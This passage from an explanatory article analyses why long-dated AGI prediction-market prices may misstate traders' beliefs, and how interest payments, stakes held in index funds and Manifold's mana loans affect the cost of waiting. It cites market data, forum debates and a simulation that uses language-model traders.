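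A λ above 1 among bond buyers would explain the fall, since news of faster progress would then make safe savings more attractive. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the fall could instead mean that the average release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. AI gains might also go to rich people who save most of what they receive, or strengthen the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi do not think their data can show which explanation is right.

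Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, also studied open models, which anyone can download and modify. Long-term yields fell after closed releases and rose after open ones, so the total effect of AI news on yields may be smaller than the effect of closed releases alone.

American real rates have risen since 2020, but AI news does not appear to explain the rise, so it gives little support to Chow and colleagues. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, found that long-run estimates of the real rate rose by roughly one percentage point overall but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day windows around AI releases. They drew on the earlier studies for their AI dates, so this is not independent confirmation. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also raise rates, whatever the value of λ,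 and a Reuters columnist suggested that bond markets may finally be repricing for AI spending plans.

Theory doesn't settle the direction either, because a small change in who owns which assets can reverse the result. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a newer paper by Maresca, in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains go to owners of risky assets, and the people whose saving sets the price of bonds may end up consuming less. Chow and colleagues had argued that inequality would matter little, because the wealthiest investors dominate asset prices and growth of 30% could hardly happen without benefiting everyone. In Maresca's 2025 model, interest rates rose before AI's arrival even though savings became more valuable.

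### Contracts on extinction

In a contract on human extinction, λ is zero. YES can never pay a living holder, so it is worth nothing to a trader. NO pays in every outcome the trader could live to see, which makes it as good as a bank deposit. Over five years at 4% interest, buying NO therefore earns more than a deposit only if YES costs more than 17.8 cents. That threshold is the same whether the trader puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%, and it is also the threshold for someone certain that AGI won't come. Nobody can therefore infer what profit-seeking traders believe from a price between zero and 17.8 cents.

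Other motives can set the price instead. One regular Manifold user has complained that a few very rich accounts peg long-term markets, often on AI extinction, at whatever level they like. Holding YES in these markets is almost certain to lose mana, but the holders may accept that to draw attention to the risk. The user gives no figures, so it is hard to know how often this happens, but it is what one would expect when YES buyers want publicity and NO buyers must tie up mana for years to correct the price.

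### Whether anyone will pay

Traders waiting for a payout already face some risk that the exchange will fail. If AGI makes failure more likely, that risk also pushes the YES price below the probability traders assign to YES. Suppose the exchange has a 95% chance of paying NO holders if AGI hasn't arrived, but only an 80% chance of paying YES holders after AGI. Even if money keeps its value, the effective λ is 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, and a 40% belief in YES produces a price of 36 cents.

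Payment depends on who holds power after AGI as well as on the exchange. In the comments on Jakob's post, Marcel D worried that whoever held a bet just before AGI might not get paid, and asked why a company or government with total control would honour private claims it could simply take. More optimistically, Shulman argued that governments that want to build AGI need computing power and talent, so they have an incentive to make credible promises to the people who supply them. It's less clear that those promises would cover people who had only bet on the outcome.

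Contracts promise a fixed number of dollars, so what winnings can buy also depends on how prices change before they are paid. Inflation would reduce it, and falling prices would increase it. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to push prices down. Andrews and Farboodi found tentative signs in bond prices that investors expected lower long-run inflation after model releases. If stakes were held in a share index, the value of winnings would depend instead on whether AGI raises or destroys the value of shares.

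### What this means for an AGI price

If YES on "AGI before 2031" costs 60 cents, the price odds are 3 to 2, and dividing them by λ gives the odds traders believe. If λ is 0.25, traders believe the probability is 86%, and if λ is 2, they believe it is 43%. Without some idea of λ, a reader can't tell whether 60% is higher or lower than what traders believe.

The contract's rules narrow the range of λ somewhat. λ is probably closer to 1 for Kalshi's announcement contract than for a contract that requires explosive growth, because a company could announce AGI years before the economy changes much, or without changing it at all. Even so, price changes can mislead. If traders began to fear for their jobs and λ doubled from 1 to 2, YES would rise from 60 to 75 cents even if no one changed their forecast.

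## Interest on stakes and stakes held as investments

An exchange can invest the collateral behind its contracts in short-term government debt until the contracts resolve, and pass the return on to traders to compensate them for the wait. A more ambitious design keeps the stakes in shares, so that people who would otherwise own an index fund don't forgo stock returns by betting.

### How a position earns interest

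Kalshi, Polymarket and Interactive Brokers all pay interest on a position's current market value, whatever the trader paid for it. Suppose the rate is 3.5% and the believer holds 100 YES contracts at 60 cents while the doubter holds 100 NO contracts at 40 cents. In the first year the believer earns $2.10 and the doubter $1.40. If YES then rises to 75 cents, the believer's interest rises to about $2.63 a year and the doubter's falls to about 88 cents. The total stays at $3.50 because a YES contract and a NO contract together are worth a dollar.

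Paying interest on market value suits the exchange because it never owes interest on more than the collateral it holds. If it paid interest on the purchase price, it could owe more. For example, if the believer sells to a newcomer at 75 cents, the newcomer has paid $75 and the doubter $40, so the exchange would owe interest on $115 while holding only $100.

Traders bear some risk in exchange for this interest, because they earn it on the current market value of their position. In Maresca's example, someone buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price drops to 25 cents. That trader now earns interest on $250, whereas $500 in Treasury bills would still earn interest on $500. In Interactive Brokers' example, a $400 position instead rises to $650 and earns about 7 cents a day at 4%.

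Losers keep the interest they have already received. Torres (2024), an economist at Interactive Brokers, presents this in *ForecastEx* as a consolation for investors who choose the wrong side, but it is a small one. If YES stayed at 60 cents for four years and then lost, a buyer with a $60 stake would have collected $8.40 in interest.

### Closing the no-trade band

Interest has a much larger effect on the decision to trade. If stakes earn no interest, the earlier trader, who puts the chance of AGI within five years at 30% and can earn 4% elsewhere, buys YES only below 24.7 cents and NO only when YES is above 42.5 cents.

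Now suppose the exchange pays 4% interest on positions and YES trades at 28 cents. If the price stays near that level, five years of interest is worth about 5 cents today. The chance of winning is worth another 24.7 cents, so the contract is worth 29.6 cents and the trader buys it. If YES trades at 32 cents instead, it is worth 30.4 cents by the same calculation, so the trader doesn't buy it. NO then costs 68 cents and is worth 69.6 cents, so the trader buys NO. The price below which the trader buys YES and the price above which the trader buys NO are now both 30 cents, which matches the trader's actual belief.

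If YES costs q and the trader expects the price to average q until resolution, the interest is worth q(1 − D) today. YES is therefore worth pD + q(1 − D), which exceeds its cost q exactly when p exceeds q. By the same calculation, NO is worth more than its cost exactly when p is below q, so even a small disagreement with the price is enough reason to trade.

This works only if the exchange pays the trader's own discount rate. The table shows how much of the band remains over five years when the exchange pays 3.5%, for the same trader with different alternatives.

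| What the trader's money could earn or save elsewhere | Width without interest | Width with 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, in a deposit | 17.8 cents | 2.6 cents |
| 6%, by paying off a loan | 25.3 cents | 12.3 cents |
| 10%, in shares | 37.9 cents | 28.4 cents |

Paying interest on stakes nearly solves the problem for a cautious saver. For someone who expects a 10% return from shares, it narrows the band of prices at which they wouldn't trade by only a quarter. That person still wouldn't trade at any YES price between 21.5 and 49.9 cents.

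The comparison with shares is a little unfair because part of their expected return compensates for risk. In principle, a trader could borrow money to buy the contracts and keep the shares. The relevant rate is then the borrowing rate, which at 6% leaves a band of about 12 cents.

*Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* calculates that a ten-year bet on Interactive Brokers needs an edge of about 20% over traditional investments, even though the exchange paid interest at the time of only half a point less than the federal funds rate (the rate at which American banks lend to one another overnight). Half a point a year compounds to only about 5% over ten years. A 20% gap requires an alternative that earns about 1.8 points a year more than the exchange pays, which is a modest assumption for shares but a demanding one for a bank account.

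Interest also weakens the pull towards 50%, because the side that ties up more money earns more interest. In the earlier two-year example, correcting the 22-cent price has an expected return of 2.6% without interest. Paying 4% annual interest on the position raises that to about 10.7%, which is more than the bank's 8.2%. The trader still has a 20% chance of losing the stake, so interest doesn't make correcting small errors attractive to people who dislike risk.

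Paying interest on stakes would distort the prices of contracts on human extinction, because only NO can pay a living holder. If stakes earn the deposit rate, NO returns more than a deposit whenever YES costs more than zero, so profit-seeking traders would push the price of YES towards zero even if they thought extinction likely.

### Paying more than the safe rate

An exchange could try to attract investors who expect to earn 10% elsewhere by paying them 10%. On $1 million of collateral, raising the rate from 3.5% to 10% would cost the exchange $65,000 a year. Kalshi already runs a promotion of this kind for perpetual futures, contracts without an expiry date that track the price of an asset such as bitcoin or gold. Eligible traders earn 7% on their open positions, twice the ordinary rate, until Kalshi has paid out $7 million.

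In a binary market that pays interest on stakes, someone with no opinion about AGI can buy one YES share and one NO share for a total of one dollar, collect the interest, and get the dollar back whatever happens. Polymarket lets users create such pairs directly, and its reward formula counts YES and NO holdings together. At an interest rate of 10%, much of the subsidy could go to people who never bet on the question.

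Those pairs have some use, because market makers keep both kinds of contract in stock to sell to whoever arrives, and interest reduces the cost. But a large amount of money in the market would no longer be evidence that many people had opinions about the outcome. Maresca suggests studying rates that rise with the time to resolution, or interest on the money a trader originally committed. Higher rates on distant contracts would target the right markets, but they would also make the loophole most profitable there.

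### What the exchanges pay

Kalshi began paying interest on October 10, 2024, at 4.05% on both cash and open positions "in any markets". By December 2026 it was paying 3.50%. It values positions at their last traded prices at midnight Eastern Time, calculates interest daily and pays it monthly. Traders need an average monthly balance of at least $250 to earn interest, so the believer's $60 would earn nothing without other money in the account.

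Kalshi applies these terms to all its prediction markets, including its AGI contracts. But it pays interest only to eligible users in the United States and its territories. A holder elsewhere gets no interest and still faces the full no-trade band.

Polymarket began paying what it calls holding rewards in September 2025, according to Maresca. It says their purpose is to keep "long-term pricing accurate". It samples each user's positions at a random moment every hour, values them at the midpoint between bid and offer, and pays 4% a year on that value, paid daily. In its example, 30,000 YES shares at 53 cents and 10,000 NO shares at 45 cents are worth $20,400 and earn about 9 cents an hour.

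Polymarket pays interest only on stakes in selected markets. Its list in March 2026 had 13 events, covering American elections, whether five foreign leaders would stay in office, and a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, but nothing on AGI. In December 2026 it still offered 4% in "eligible markets". Both exchanges carry contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI, so two traders making much the same bet may receive different treatment.

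Interactive Brokers pays its coupon on contracts from ForecastEx but does not promise it on those from Kalshi, which it also carries. Torres gave the rate in August 2024 as 4.83%, half a percentage point below the middle of the Federal Reserve's target range. Two years later, Interactive Brokers' *Prediction Markets* gave it as 3.13%. The company lists technology among its contract categories but does not name an AGI contract.

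| Venue | Latest rate | Source of the money | Do AGI contracts qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 3.50% (December 2026) | Kalshi, which doesn't itemise the funding | Yes, for eligible US users |
| Polymarket | 4.00% (December 2026) | Polymarket's treasury | None on the March 2026 list |
| Interactive Brokers | 3.13% (August 2026) | Interest earned on collateral | Unclear whether ForecastEx has any |

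The source of interest payments affects how long they are likely to last. ForecastEx returns interest earned on its members' deposits, as Legal Sports Report explains, so a larger market generates more interest to pay out. Polymarket pays from its own funds, so each additional dollar in an eligible market increases its expenses. It reserves the right to limit total payments and change the rate.

None of the three exchanges guarantees its rate until resolution. Someone who buys a five-year AGI contract therefore has to guess what the exchange will pay in later years, whereas a five-year government bond's yield is fixed at purchase. But the falls in rates at Kalshi and Interactive Brokers did not necessarily widen the no-trade band, because returns on cash elsewhere move with the same official rates. According to *Tipos de interés*, Interactive Brokers' page of interest rates, clients with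 more than $100,000 also earn 3.13% on idle cash above $10,000, so they lose no interest by moving that cash into ForecastEx contracts.

### Maresca's experiment

Real markets can't yet show how well this works over long periods. When Maresca published in February 2026, no market with a horizon of more than a year and a half had both opened and settled under the new rules. By December 2026, Kalshi had been making payments for just over two years and Polymarket for 15 months. Comparisons between distant and near markets also don't separate the cost of waiting from the difficulty of forecasting distant events.

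Maresca avoided both problems by simulating markets in which language models did the trading. In a 2 × 2 design, markets resolved after either four days or two years, and either paid interest on positions or did not. Each of the four combinations ran for 100 sessions, with ten traders per session.

All the traders were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and each began with $10,000. Maresca instructed half of them to have a high tolerance for risk and the other half to have a medium tolerance. Pilot runs also included cautious traders, but they rarely bought contracts, so Maresca left them out.

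The event's true probability was 5% in half the sessions and 95% in the rest. Traders didn't know this, but each saw the results of 200 draws made with the session's true probability, which gave a good but imperfect estimate. One trader who saw 12 successes estimated the probability at 6.4%, then offered to buy NO at 90 and 88 cents and a little YES at 4 cents.

After ten rounds of trading, the traders divided their remaining cash between a safe asset and a risky one. Over two years, the safe asset returned 8% and the risky one 20% on average, while both returned almost nothing over four days. When positions earned interest, they earned the safe asset's return on their market value at the end of trading.

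| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Four days, interest | Two years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Final gap between bid and offer | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 1.1 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Trading volume per session | $135,239 | $120,057 | $143,590 | $157,395 |

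Lengthening the wait raised the average error by 0.72 points without interest but by only 0.12 points with interest, about 83% less. The gap between the final price and the traders' own average estimate followed the same pattern, rising from 1.6 to 2.3 points when the wait lengthened without interest. This suggests that traders noticed pricing errors they could profit from but chose to keep their money for the other assets.

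Interest affected participation most clearly, raising the share of wealth in two-year contracts from 17% to 62%, although traders still held more in the four-day markets. The remaining difference is consistent with some traders still preferring the risky asset. Interest also raised trading volume, but it narrowed the final gap between bid and offer only slightly, and that change was not statistically significant.

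### How far to trust the result

The 0.72-point increase is far below the 6-point bias that the extended Antweiler model predicted, but Maresca's figure measures the increase in the average size of errors in either direction, and random errors can partly hide a consistent bias. Even so, the average bias can't exceed the average size of the errors, which was 2.8 points, so the model overstated the bias in these markets by at least a factor of two.

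The 83% figure is much less certain. Given its margin of error, interest could have removed anywhere from about an eighth of the added error to all of it. The result also depends on which price is used. Maresca's main results use the price of the last trade, as Kalshi does. With the midpoint between bid and offer, which Polymarket uses, neither the harm from a long wait nor the benefit of interest was statistically significant in the final round. The increase in participation doesn't depend on the choice of price.

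A larger doubt about Maresca's simulation is that its traders all had equally good information, so withdrawing most of their money removed little knowledge. In a real market, the best forecasters may also have the best other uses for their money, and so leave first when waiting is expensive. The simulation could then understate both the damage from locking up money and the benefit of bringing those forecasters back.

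Other features of the design exaggerate the cost of waiting. The simulated traders couldn't sell after the tenth round, whereas a real trader can sell an AGI contract years before it resolves. The simulated traders also received interest on a single closing price, so they didn't face two years of changes in the value on which the exchange pays interest. And language models may respond to instructions about risk differently from people with their own savings at stake.

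Unlike the simulated contracts, many AGI contracts have more than two years to run, so the difference between safe interest and share returns has longer to compound. Several also differ by trading near the middle of the range, where theory predicts less bias than at 5% or 95%. For a 60-cent AGI contract, the extra participation may matter more than any direct correction of the price. Maresca makes a similar case for interest, citing evidence that thin markets are easier to manipulate.

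### Keeping the stakes in shares

Some forecasters would go further and denominate bets in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The exchange would hold a unit of the fund, initially worth $1, for each pair of contracts instead of a dollar. The winner would receive the unit with all its growth and dividends, and the loser would receive nothing.

Suppose a trader who gives YES a 30% chance buys 100 YES contracts for $30. If the fund grows by 10% a year and YES wins after five years, the trader collects 100 units worth $161. An investor with the same belief who would otherwise hold the fund values YES at 30% of a unit and NO at 70%, however long the wait. This removes the no-trade band for that investor, and the exchange does not need to promise a 10% return. If share prices fall, the exchange still owes only the units it holds.

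If stakes were held in shares, people who don't want shares would risk a fall in the stock market as well as losing the bet. A market could instead keep stakes in Treasury bills and let traders who want more risk borrow to buy shares separately. That gives everyone a choice, but it works well only for people who can borrow at close to the Treasury bill rate.

AGI creates a more serious difficulty, because it may change the value of the fund. Suppose traders put the chance of AGI at 30% and expect the fund to be worth twice as much with AGI as without it. If a unit is worth $1 without AGI, the expected payout is 0.30 × $2, or 60 cents, for YES and 0.70 × $1, or 70 cents, for NO. A unit's expected value is therefore $1.30. YES accounts for 60 of those 130 cents, so it trades at about 46% of a unit even though traders think the chance of AGI is 30%.

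This can happen even if the fund doesn't double from its present value. If AGI would raise the fund by half and a disappointing AI industry would lower it by a quarter, it is still worth twice as much with AGI as without. If NO wins during a collapse in AI shares, the contract pays the winners in those depressed shares.

The 46% also assumes that a dollar is worth as much to traders after AGI as before. The figure changes if λ, the relative value of a dollar in a world with AGI (section three), is not 1. The contract trades at the odds traders believe, multiplied by λ and by the relative value of the fund.

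| Fund with AGI, compared with no AGI | Value of a dollar with AGI (λ) | Price if traders believe 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 1 | 46% |
| Twice as high | 0.5 | 30% |
| Twice as high | 2 | 63% |
| Half as high | 1 | 18% |

In the second row, the two distortions cancel. This would happen for investors who keep all their wealth in the fund, if each doubling of wealth halves the value they place on another dollar. AGI doubles both their wealth and their winnings, so the winnings are worth as much to them as they would be without AGI. For these investors, the price of a contract in fund units is a better estimate of the probability than the price of a contract in dollars, which would be 18%.

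The third row describes people who lose their wages to AGI while shareholders prosper. They have two reasons to pay extra for YES: it pays more, and it pays when they are poorer.

An exchange could use the distortion to learn how investors expect AGI to affect shares, by offering the same AGI question in two forms, one backed by Treasury bills and one by the fund. If the first traded at 30% and the second at 46%, the odds in the second would be about twice those in the first. As long as the same people set both prices, λ affects both equally, so the difference would mean that traders expected AGI to double the fund's relative value. The comparison would need enough trading to support two contracts, and there is often too little for one.

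## Play-money loans on Manifold

Interest pays traders to leave their money in a market that resolves far in the future. Manifold has mostly used position loans instead, which return the stake while the bet is still open. Manifold lends a trader mana against an open position, and the trader repays it when they sell or the market resolves. Manifold can lend freely because it issues the currency itself.

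### A daily loan, step by step

Suppose a trader stakes M100 on an AGI question that resolves in five years, and each day Manifold lends back 1% of the stake that is still locked. The first loan is M1, which leaves M99 locked, so the second is M0.99. After T days the trader has received 1 − 0.99^T of the stake, which is 26% after 30 days, 63% after 100 days and 97% after a year. The trader can spend this mana on other bets while keeping every share in the original one.

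The trader repays the loan when the bet resolves. If the bet wins, it pays M200, Manifold deducts the M100 it has lent, and the trader keeps the rest. If it loses, it pays nothing and the trader still owes M100. The trader gains or loses M100, just as without loans, but bears most of the cost of the stake after five years rather than at the start.

That delay is worth a lot to anyone with other uses for mana. If the trader discounts the future at 10% a year, M100 in five years is worth M62 today. A fair bet returns M100 on average, so without loans the trader loses M38 in present value on a M100 stake. With loans, the trader also receives M100 in instalments worth M97.5 today. The M100 repayment falls on the same day as the expected M100 return and cancels it, so the loss is M2.5.

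*Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026), by the trader EvanDaniel, gives a shortcut to nearly the same answer. With loans of 1% a day, the average unit of mana stays locked for about 100 days, whether the market resolves in two years or twenty. At 10% a year, a 100-day wait costs about 2.6%.

The loans shrink the no-trade band in the same way. For the earlier trader, who puts the chance of AGI at 30% and could earn 10% elsewhere, the band ran from 18.6 to 56.5 cents without loans and would run from 28.8 to 32.8 cents with daily loans. Loans also reduce the problem of payouts that come too late to enjoy, because someone who expects AGI to end the world gets the stake back within months and has to repay it only if the world survives.

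All of this assumes that no limit on borrowing gets in the way, and Manifold's limits often do.

### The one-week coin flip

In January 2026 the trader brod criticised the loans in *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, using the example of a M100 bet on a coin flip that pays out in a week. Discounting the future at 1% a day, brod calculated that the bet lost M6.8 in value without loans and M6.6 with them, so the loans were worth only M0.2.

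This is consistent with the five-year calculation, because in a week the loans return only about 7% of the stake, and the trader has to repay it almost at once. With loans, the average unit of mana stays locked for 6.8 days instead of 7, compared with 100 days instead of 1,825 in the five-year bet. Loans do little for short bets, which normally lose little by waiting. brod's losses look large because the discount rate makes M100 a year from now worth less than M3 today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the coin flip would lose only M0.18 even without loans.

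brod's broader claim is also correct. As long as the trader discounts the future at all, loans paid in instalments can't make up the whole loss, however fast they come. Only a loan of the full stake on the first day could do that. brod notes that bets between friends already work this way, since neither friend puts up any money and the loser pays at the end.

### Loans from 2022 to 2025

Manifold was experimenting with loans by May 2022, according to *Manifold Markets* (Congdon, 2022). That August, it adopted code that returned some of each stake every week and collected repayment when the trader sold (Manifold, 2022). A later version lent traders 2% of the remaining stake every day. In Manifold's example, a M1,000 bet brought M20 the next day and M19.60 the day after. Manifold said the loans were meant to make it worthwhile to bet on markets that would take months or years to resolve.

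Traders commenting on EvanDaniel's *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026) recalled that the daily loan rate was 4% long ago and was more recently cut from 1.5% to 1%. At 4%, the average unit of mana would stay locked for only 25 days.

Manifold ended loans in 2024, when it tried to combine play money with cash prizes. It planned to use a "sweepstakes" model, which Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) describes as a legal way to reconstruct gambling. The changes took effect on May 1. Thunberg (2024) warned users in *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* that donating a dollar to charity would now cost M1,000 rather than M100. In *Why pivot*, SG explained on Manifold's behalf that offering cash prizes meant treating mana as a liability. Manifold probably ended loans because it would have lost real dollars if a user borrowed mana,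 cashed it in and never repaid the loan. A frequent trader with the username "Manifold user" confirmed on the Effective Altruism Forum that year that the pivot had ended loans.

Manifold didn't replace the loans with interest. In September 2024, traders in a small Manifold market gave a 13% chance that the site would start paying interest on shares at close to the US Treasury rate.

The cash prizes got less use than Manifold had hoped, and in March 2025 it told its investors it had returned to play money. Loans were back by about the middle of that year. In the comments on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), a trader called AnonUser said they had taken loans daily since about then and usually spent the whole balance by the end of the day.

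### Interest or loans?

brod wanted interest to replace loans entirely. A loan only moves payments from one date to another, whereas interest gives the trader something extra for waiting. In the coin-flip example, paying 1% of the position's value every day cuts the loss from M6.8 to M0.07. A trader whose discount rate exactly matched the interest rate would lose nothing.

The comparison is lopsided, though, and EvanDaniel objected to treating the loan system's 1% as an interest rate, since it is only the speed at which traders can borrow and nobody earns it. Paying 1% interest a day would create new mana worth more than three times the stake every year. A fairer comparison uses the 5% annual interest that Manifold briefly paid soon afterwards. The table shows how much value a fair M100 bet loses under each system, assuming the position keeps its market value, interest is paid daily and loans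 are uncapped.

| Bet and discount rate | Neither | Loans of 1% a day | Interest of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, at 1% a day | M6.8 | M6.6 | M6.7 |
| Five years, at 10% a year | M38 | M2.5 | M18 |
| Five years, at 40% a year | M81 | M8 | M69 |

At a realistic interest rate, loans do slightly better than interest even in brod's own example, and far better over five years. The 40% row is plausible for a good Manifold trader. AnonUser reported making about M4,000 a month on a net worth of about M121,000, or roughly 40% a year, and 5% interest would hardly compensate such a trader for a long wait.

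EvanDaniel made a related argument that paying the same interest on all bets gives good traders no reason to choose distant ones, because their main alternative is another bet. Interest mainly helps with the earlier decision to buy mana, when the dollars could earn interest elsewhere. EvanDaniel therefore wanted both loans and interest.

brod accepted that traders have different discount rates and proposed different interest rates to match, such as 30% a year for accounts under M10,000 and 3% for those above M1 million. This would direct most of the help to traders who are short of mana, and would create less new mana than paying everyone 30%. It would also give large traders a reason to split their holdings among several accounts.

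Ziddletwix, a trader with about M2 million, thought the debate overestimated how closely people calculate. In Ziddletwix's view, most users avoid distant markets because they get no feedback for years and can't be sure Manifold will still exist in 2029. Ordinary users also run out of mana, and a small daily loan gives them a reason to come back and trade. Interest at 5% would instead pay Ziddletwix about M100,000 a year without prompting any more useful trading.

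Another trader, Sketchy, said that if Manifold paid interest on positions, they would open a long-term market called "resolves YES" and put almost everything into it to earn the interest. EvanDaniel proposed paying interest on idle balances too, so that nobody would need a fake market to collect it. Another trader, Eliza, suggested paying interest only on ranked markets, the ones that count towards Manifold's competitive leagues. EvanDaniel replied that people could still find nearly riskless bets there, such as a bet that the S&P 500 will finish the year above 1,000.

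### The interest trial of January 2026

On January 10, 2026, three days after that exchange, Manifold announced that it was replacing the free daily loans with margin loans, which traders could take whenever they wanted at 0.03% a day. It would also pay 5% annual interest on positions in ranked markets. SG wanted more accurate prices, more activity and more fun, and considered a slow daily trickle of mana boring.

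Manifold paid interest in extra shares, so the interest's value depended on the value of the shares. In its example, M100 on YES at 50% would pay M210 after a year if YES won, compared with M200 without interest. NO holders would then gain nothing from the interest, whereas losing traders on Kalshi still receive it. Traders could sell their extra shares before resolution.

The launch went badly. One trader who had held 614 shares for about six hours was offered another 41 as interest, and several traders couldn't sell their positions at all. Others complained that they couldn't borrow because their old loans counted towards the new limit on total borrowing, initially 50% of net worth. SG raised the limit to 100% and brought back the free daily loans alongside the margin loans.

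Manifold then withdrew the interest, apparently within weeks. It gave three main reasons: interest mattered less now that daily loans were back, users had created more fake markets than expected in order to collect it, and issuing the same amount of mana in other ways would promote the site better. Sketchy's warning had proved accurate, and limiting interest to ranked markets hadn't prevented the abuse. Kalshi and Polymarket are less exposed to fake markets because they decide which markets to list.

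### The current rules

The loan rules Manifold published by April 2026 keep both kinds of loan. Anyone can claim a free loan each day worth 1% to 3% of their positions' value, depending on their membership tier. Free loans never accrue interest, but they can't exceed what the trader paid for the position. Only paying members can take margin loans, which still cost 0.03% a day.

The free loans now return the stake a little faster than in the five-year example. In January a trader called travis had a position worth M2,090 with a loan of M142, and claiming the next daily loan raised the debt to M163. The extra M21 was 1% of the whole position, not of the part not yet lent. The full stake therefore comes back in 100 days if the price doesn't change and no cap applies. The average unit of mana stays locked for about 50 days, and the loss on a fair five-year bet falls to about 1.3%.

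Several caps limit this. They depend on a trader's equity, which is the value of all positions minus outstanding loans.

| Limit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total loans, free users and Plus members | 100% of equity |
| Total loans, Pro members | 200% of equity |
| Total loans, Premium members | 300% of equity |
| New loans in a day | 10% of equity |
| Loans on any one market | 5% of equity |

Someone with M10,000 of equity can borrow up to M500 against any one market, so loans can return all of a M500 stake on a distant AGI question but only a tenth of a M5,000 stake. To qualify for loans, a market must also be listed, ranked and at least a day old, and have more than ten traders, which excludes some small user-created AGI markets.

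Margin loans are unsuitable for positions held for years. Interest of 0.03% a day comes to about 11% a year, or 55% of the loan over five years even without compounding. These loans suit a trader who expects to correct a price and sell within days. When a trader repays early, Manifold applies the mana first to margin loans, which stops the interest, and then to free loans.

### How the total cap favours short bets

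A loan against a five-year position uses up borrowing capacity for five years, while a loan against a market that resolves in a month frees that capacity when it is repaid. A trader well below the total cap can ignore this difference. A trader who has reached the cap gets no loan on a new five-year bet, so the loss from waiting rises back from about 1% to 38%.

AnonUser had this problem in January, with loans of M126,000, a net worth of M121,000 and only M200 left to spend. AnonUser saw a return of more than 5% in a three-year market but had no way to invest in it. A margin loan would have cost far more than 5% over three years, so borrowing made sense only if the price moved early enough to sell.

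Another trader, Irigi, thought that a cap on each market would do no harm even without interest, because traders could judge each bet without worrying about how long it would tie up their total allowance. Irigi also thought a total cap could work if Manifold paid interest. Without interest, a total cap would push traders towards short-term markets, where they could profit and reuse their loans sooner. Manifold ended up with a total cap and no interest, though it also kept a cap on each market.

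Margin loans also make distant markets less attractive in another way. AhronMaline, also a trader, pointed out that under the old system loans came slowly and ended when the market resolved, so traders had to hold long-term positions to build up a lot of borrowed mana. With loans available on demand, long-term positions lose that advantage. SG replied that the 5% interest was meant to make up for this, but Manifold later withdrew the interest. Free users can't take margin loans, so some of the old advantage should remain for them.

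### Leverage, bad debts and new mana

Loans make it easier to hold long-term positions, but they also let traders take more risk. If a trader with M10,000 of equity borrows another M10,000 and invests it all, a 25% fall in the value of those positions wipes out half the trader's equity. A Premium member with the same equity who borrows the maximum holds M40,000 of positions, and the same fall wipes out all of it. The 5% cap on each market forces heavy borrowers to spread their loans over at least 20 markets, but this gives little protection if all 20 concern AI and move on the same news.

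A Manifold user argued that the old loans had only masked the cost of waiting by letting people take on too much debt. This is partly right. Unlike cancelling a YES share against a NO share, a position loan leaves the original risk in place and gives the trader extra mana to risk elsewhere. That may suit someone who wants to hold several long-term bets, but a trader who spends the loans carelessly may have nothing left when the first bet loses.

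In January, some traders already owed more on a position than they could get by selling it. travis had several positions like this and kept receiving new loans against them. EvanDaniel and Eliza thought Manifold should gradually reclaim such loans. When a market resolves, Manifold deducts the full debt even if this makes the trader's balance negative.

Manifold once described negative balances caused by loans as very rare, but they can be very large. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) describes a user who noticed that prices had trouble getting close to 100% even for virtually certain outcomes. The user borrowed heavily from Manifold and other traders, lost the mana betting on Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the Canadian Conservatives, and tried to escape the debt by getting the Canadian election market resolved incorrectly. The user ended up about M5 million in debt.

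Bad debts like this add to the supply of mana, because the borrower has already passed the mana on to other people and can't repay it. Someone could also create a bad debt deliberately by moving borrowed mana to a second account and abandoning the first. Repaid loans add nothing to the supply in the long run, whereas interest creates new mana every year, and much of it goes to people who already have the most. Ziddletwix therefore considered loans much cheaper than interest, even allowing for occasional defaults.

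An exchange that takes dollars can't cover bad debts by issuing more currency. *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Kalshi nevertheless planned to let customers borrow to trade some of its contracts. Loans with interest would help traders who are short of cash, but unlike Manifold's free loans, they wouldn't remove the cost of waiting, because interest would accumulate until the contract resolved.

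### Evidence from long-dated markets

Nobody has published a measurement of how loans affect accuracy or trading volume in Manifold's long-dated markets. During the January changes, a trader called No_uh asked SG for evidence that long-dated markets had been inaccurate. SG answered that things could always be better and gave no figures.

A Manifold user compared Manifold's probabilities with outcomes from July 2023 onwards and found no consistent bias, but didn't separate long-term markets from short-term ones. Comparing prices before and after the loans ended in May 2024 wouldn't isolate the loans' effect either, because Manifold changed the value of mana, its fees and its subsidies to market creators at around the same time.

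The closest thing to a measurement is AnonUser's account of trading when the free loans briefly disappeared in January 2026. AnonUser would accept a bet with a 1.8% advantage when loans were available, but demanded 4% without them and concentrated on selling existing positions. One trader's rule of thumb can't establish how prices changed, and this one applied to bets of any length, but the higher threshold is what we would expect from the no-trade band when mana becomes harder to get.

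## Subsidised automated market makers

Loans give traders money to bet with, but traders in a quiet market also need someone to bet against. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the extreme case, in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing about it. Nobody will take the other side, so the price never reflects what that person knows. Even in a busier market, people who care only about money have a reason to hold back, because one trader's gain is another's loss and a willing counterparty may be better informed.

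Hanson's remedy is for a sponsor to fund an automated market maker, expecting to lose money on it. The sponsor gets a forecast in return, and informed traders can profit even if nobody else trades.

### The logarithmic rule

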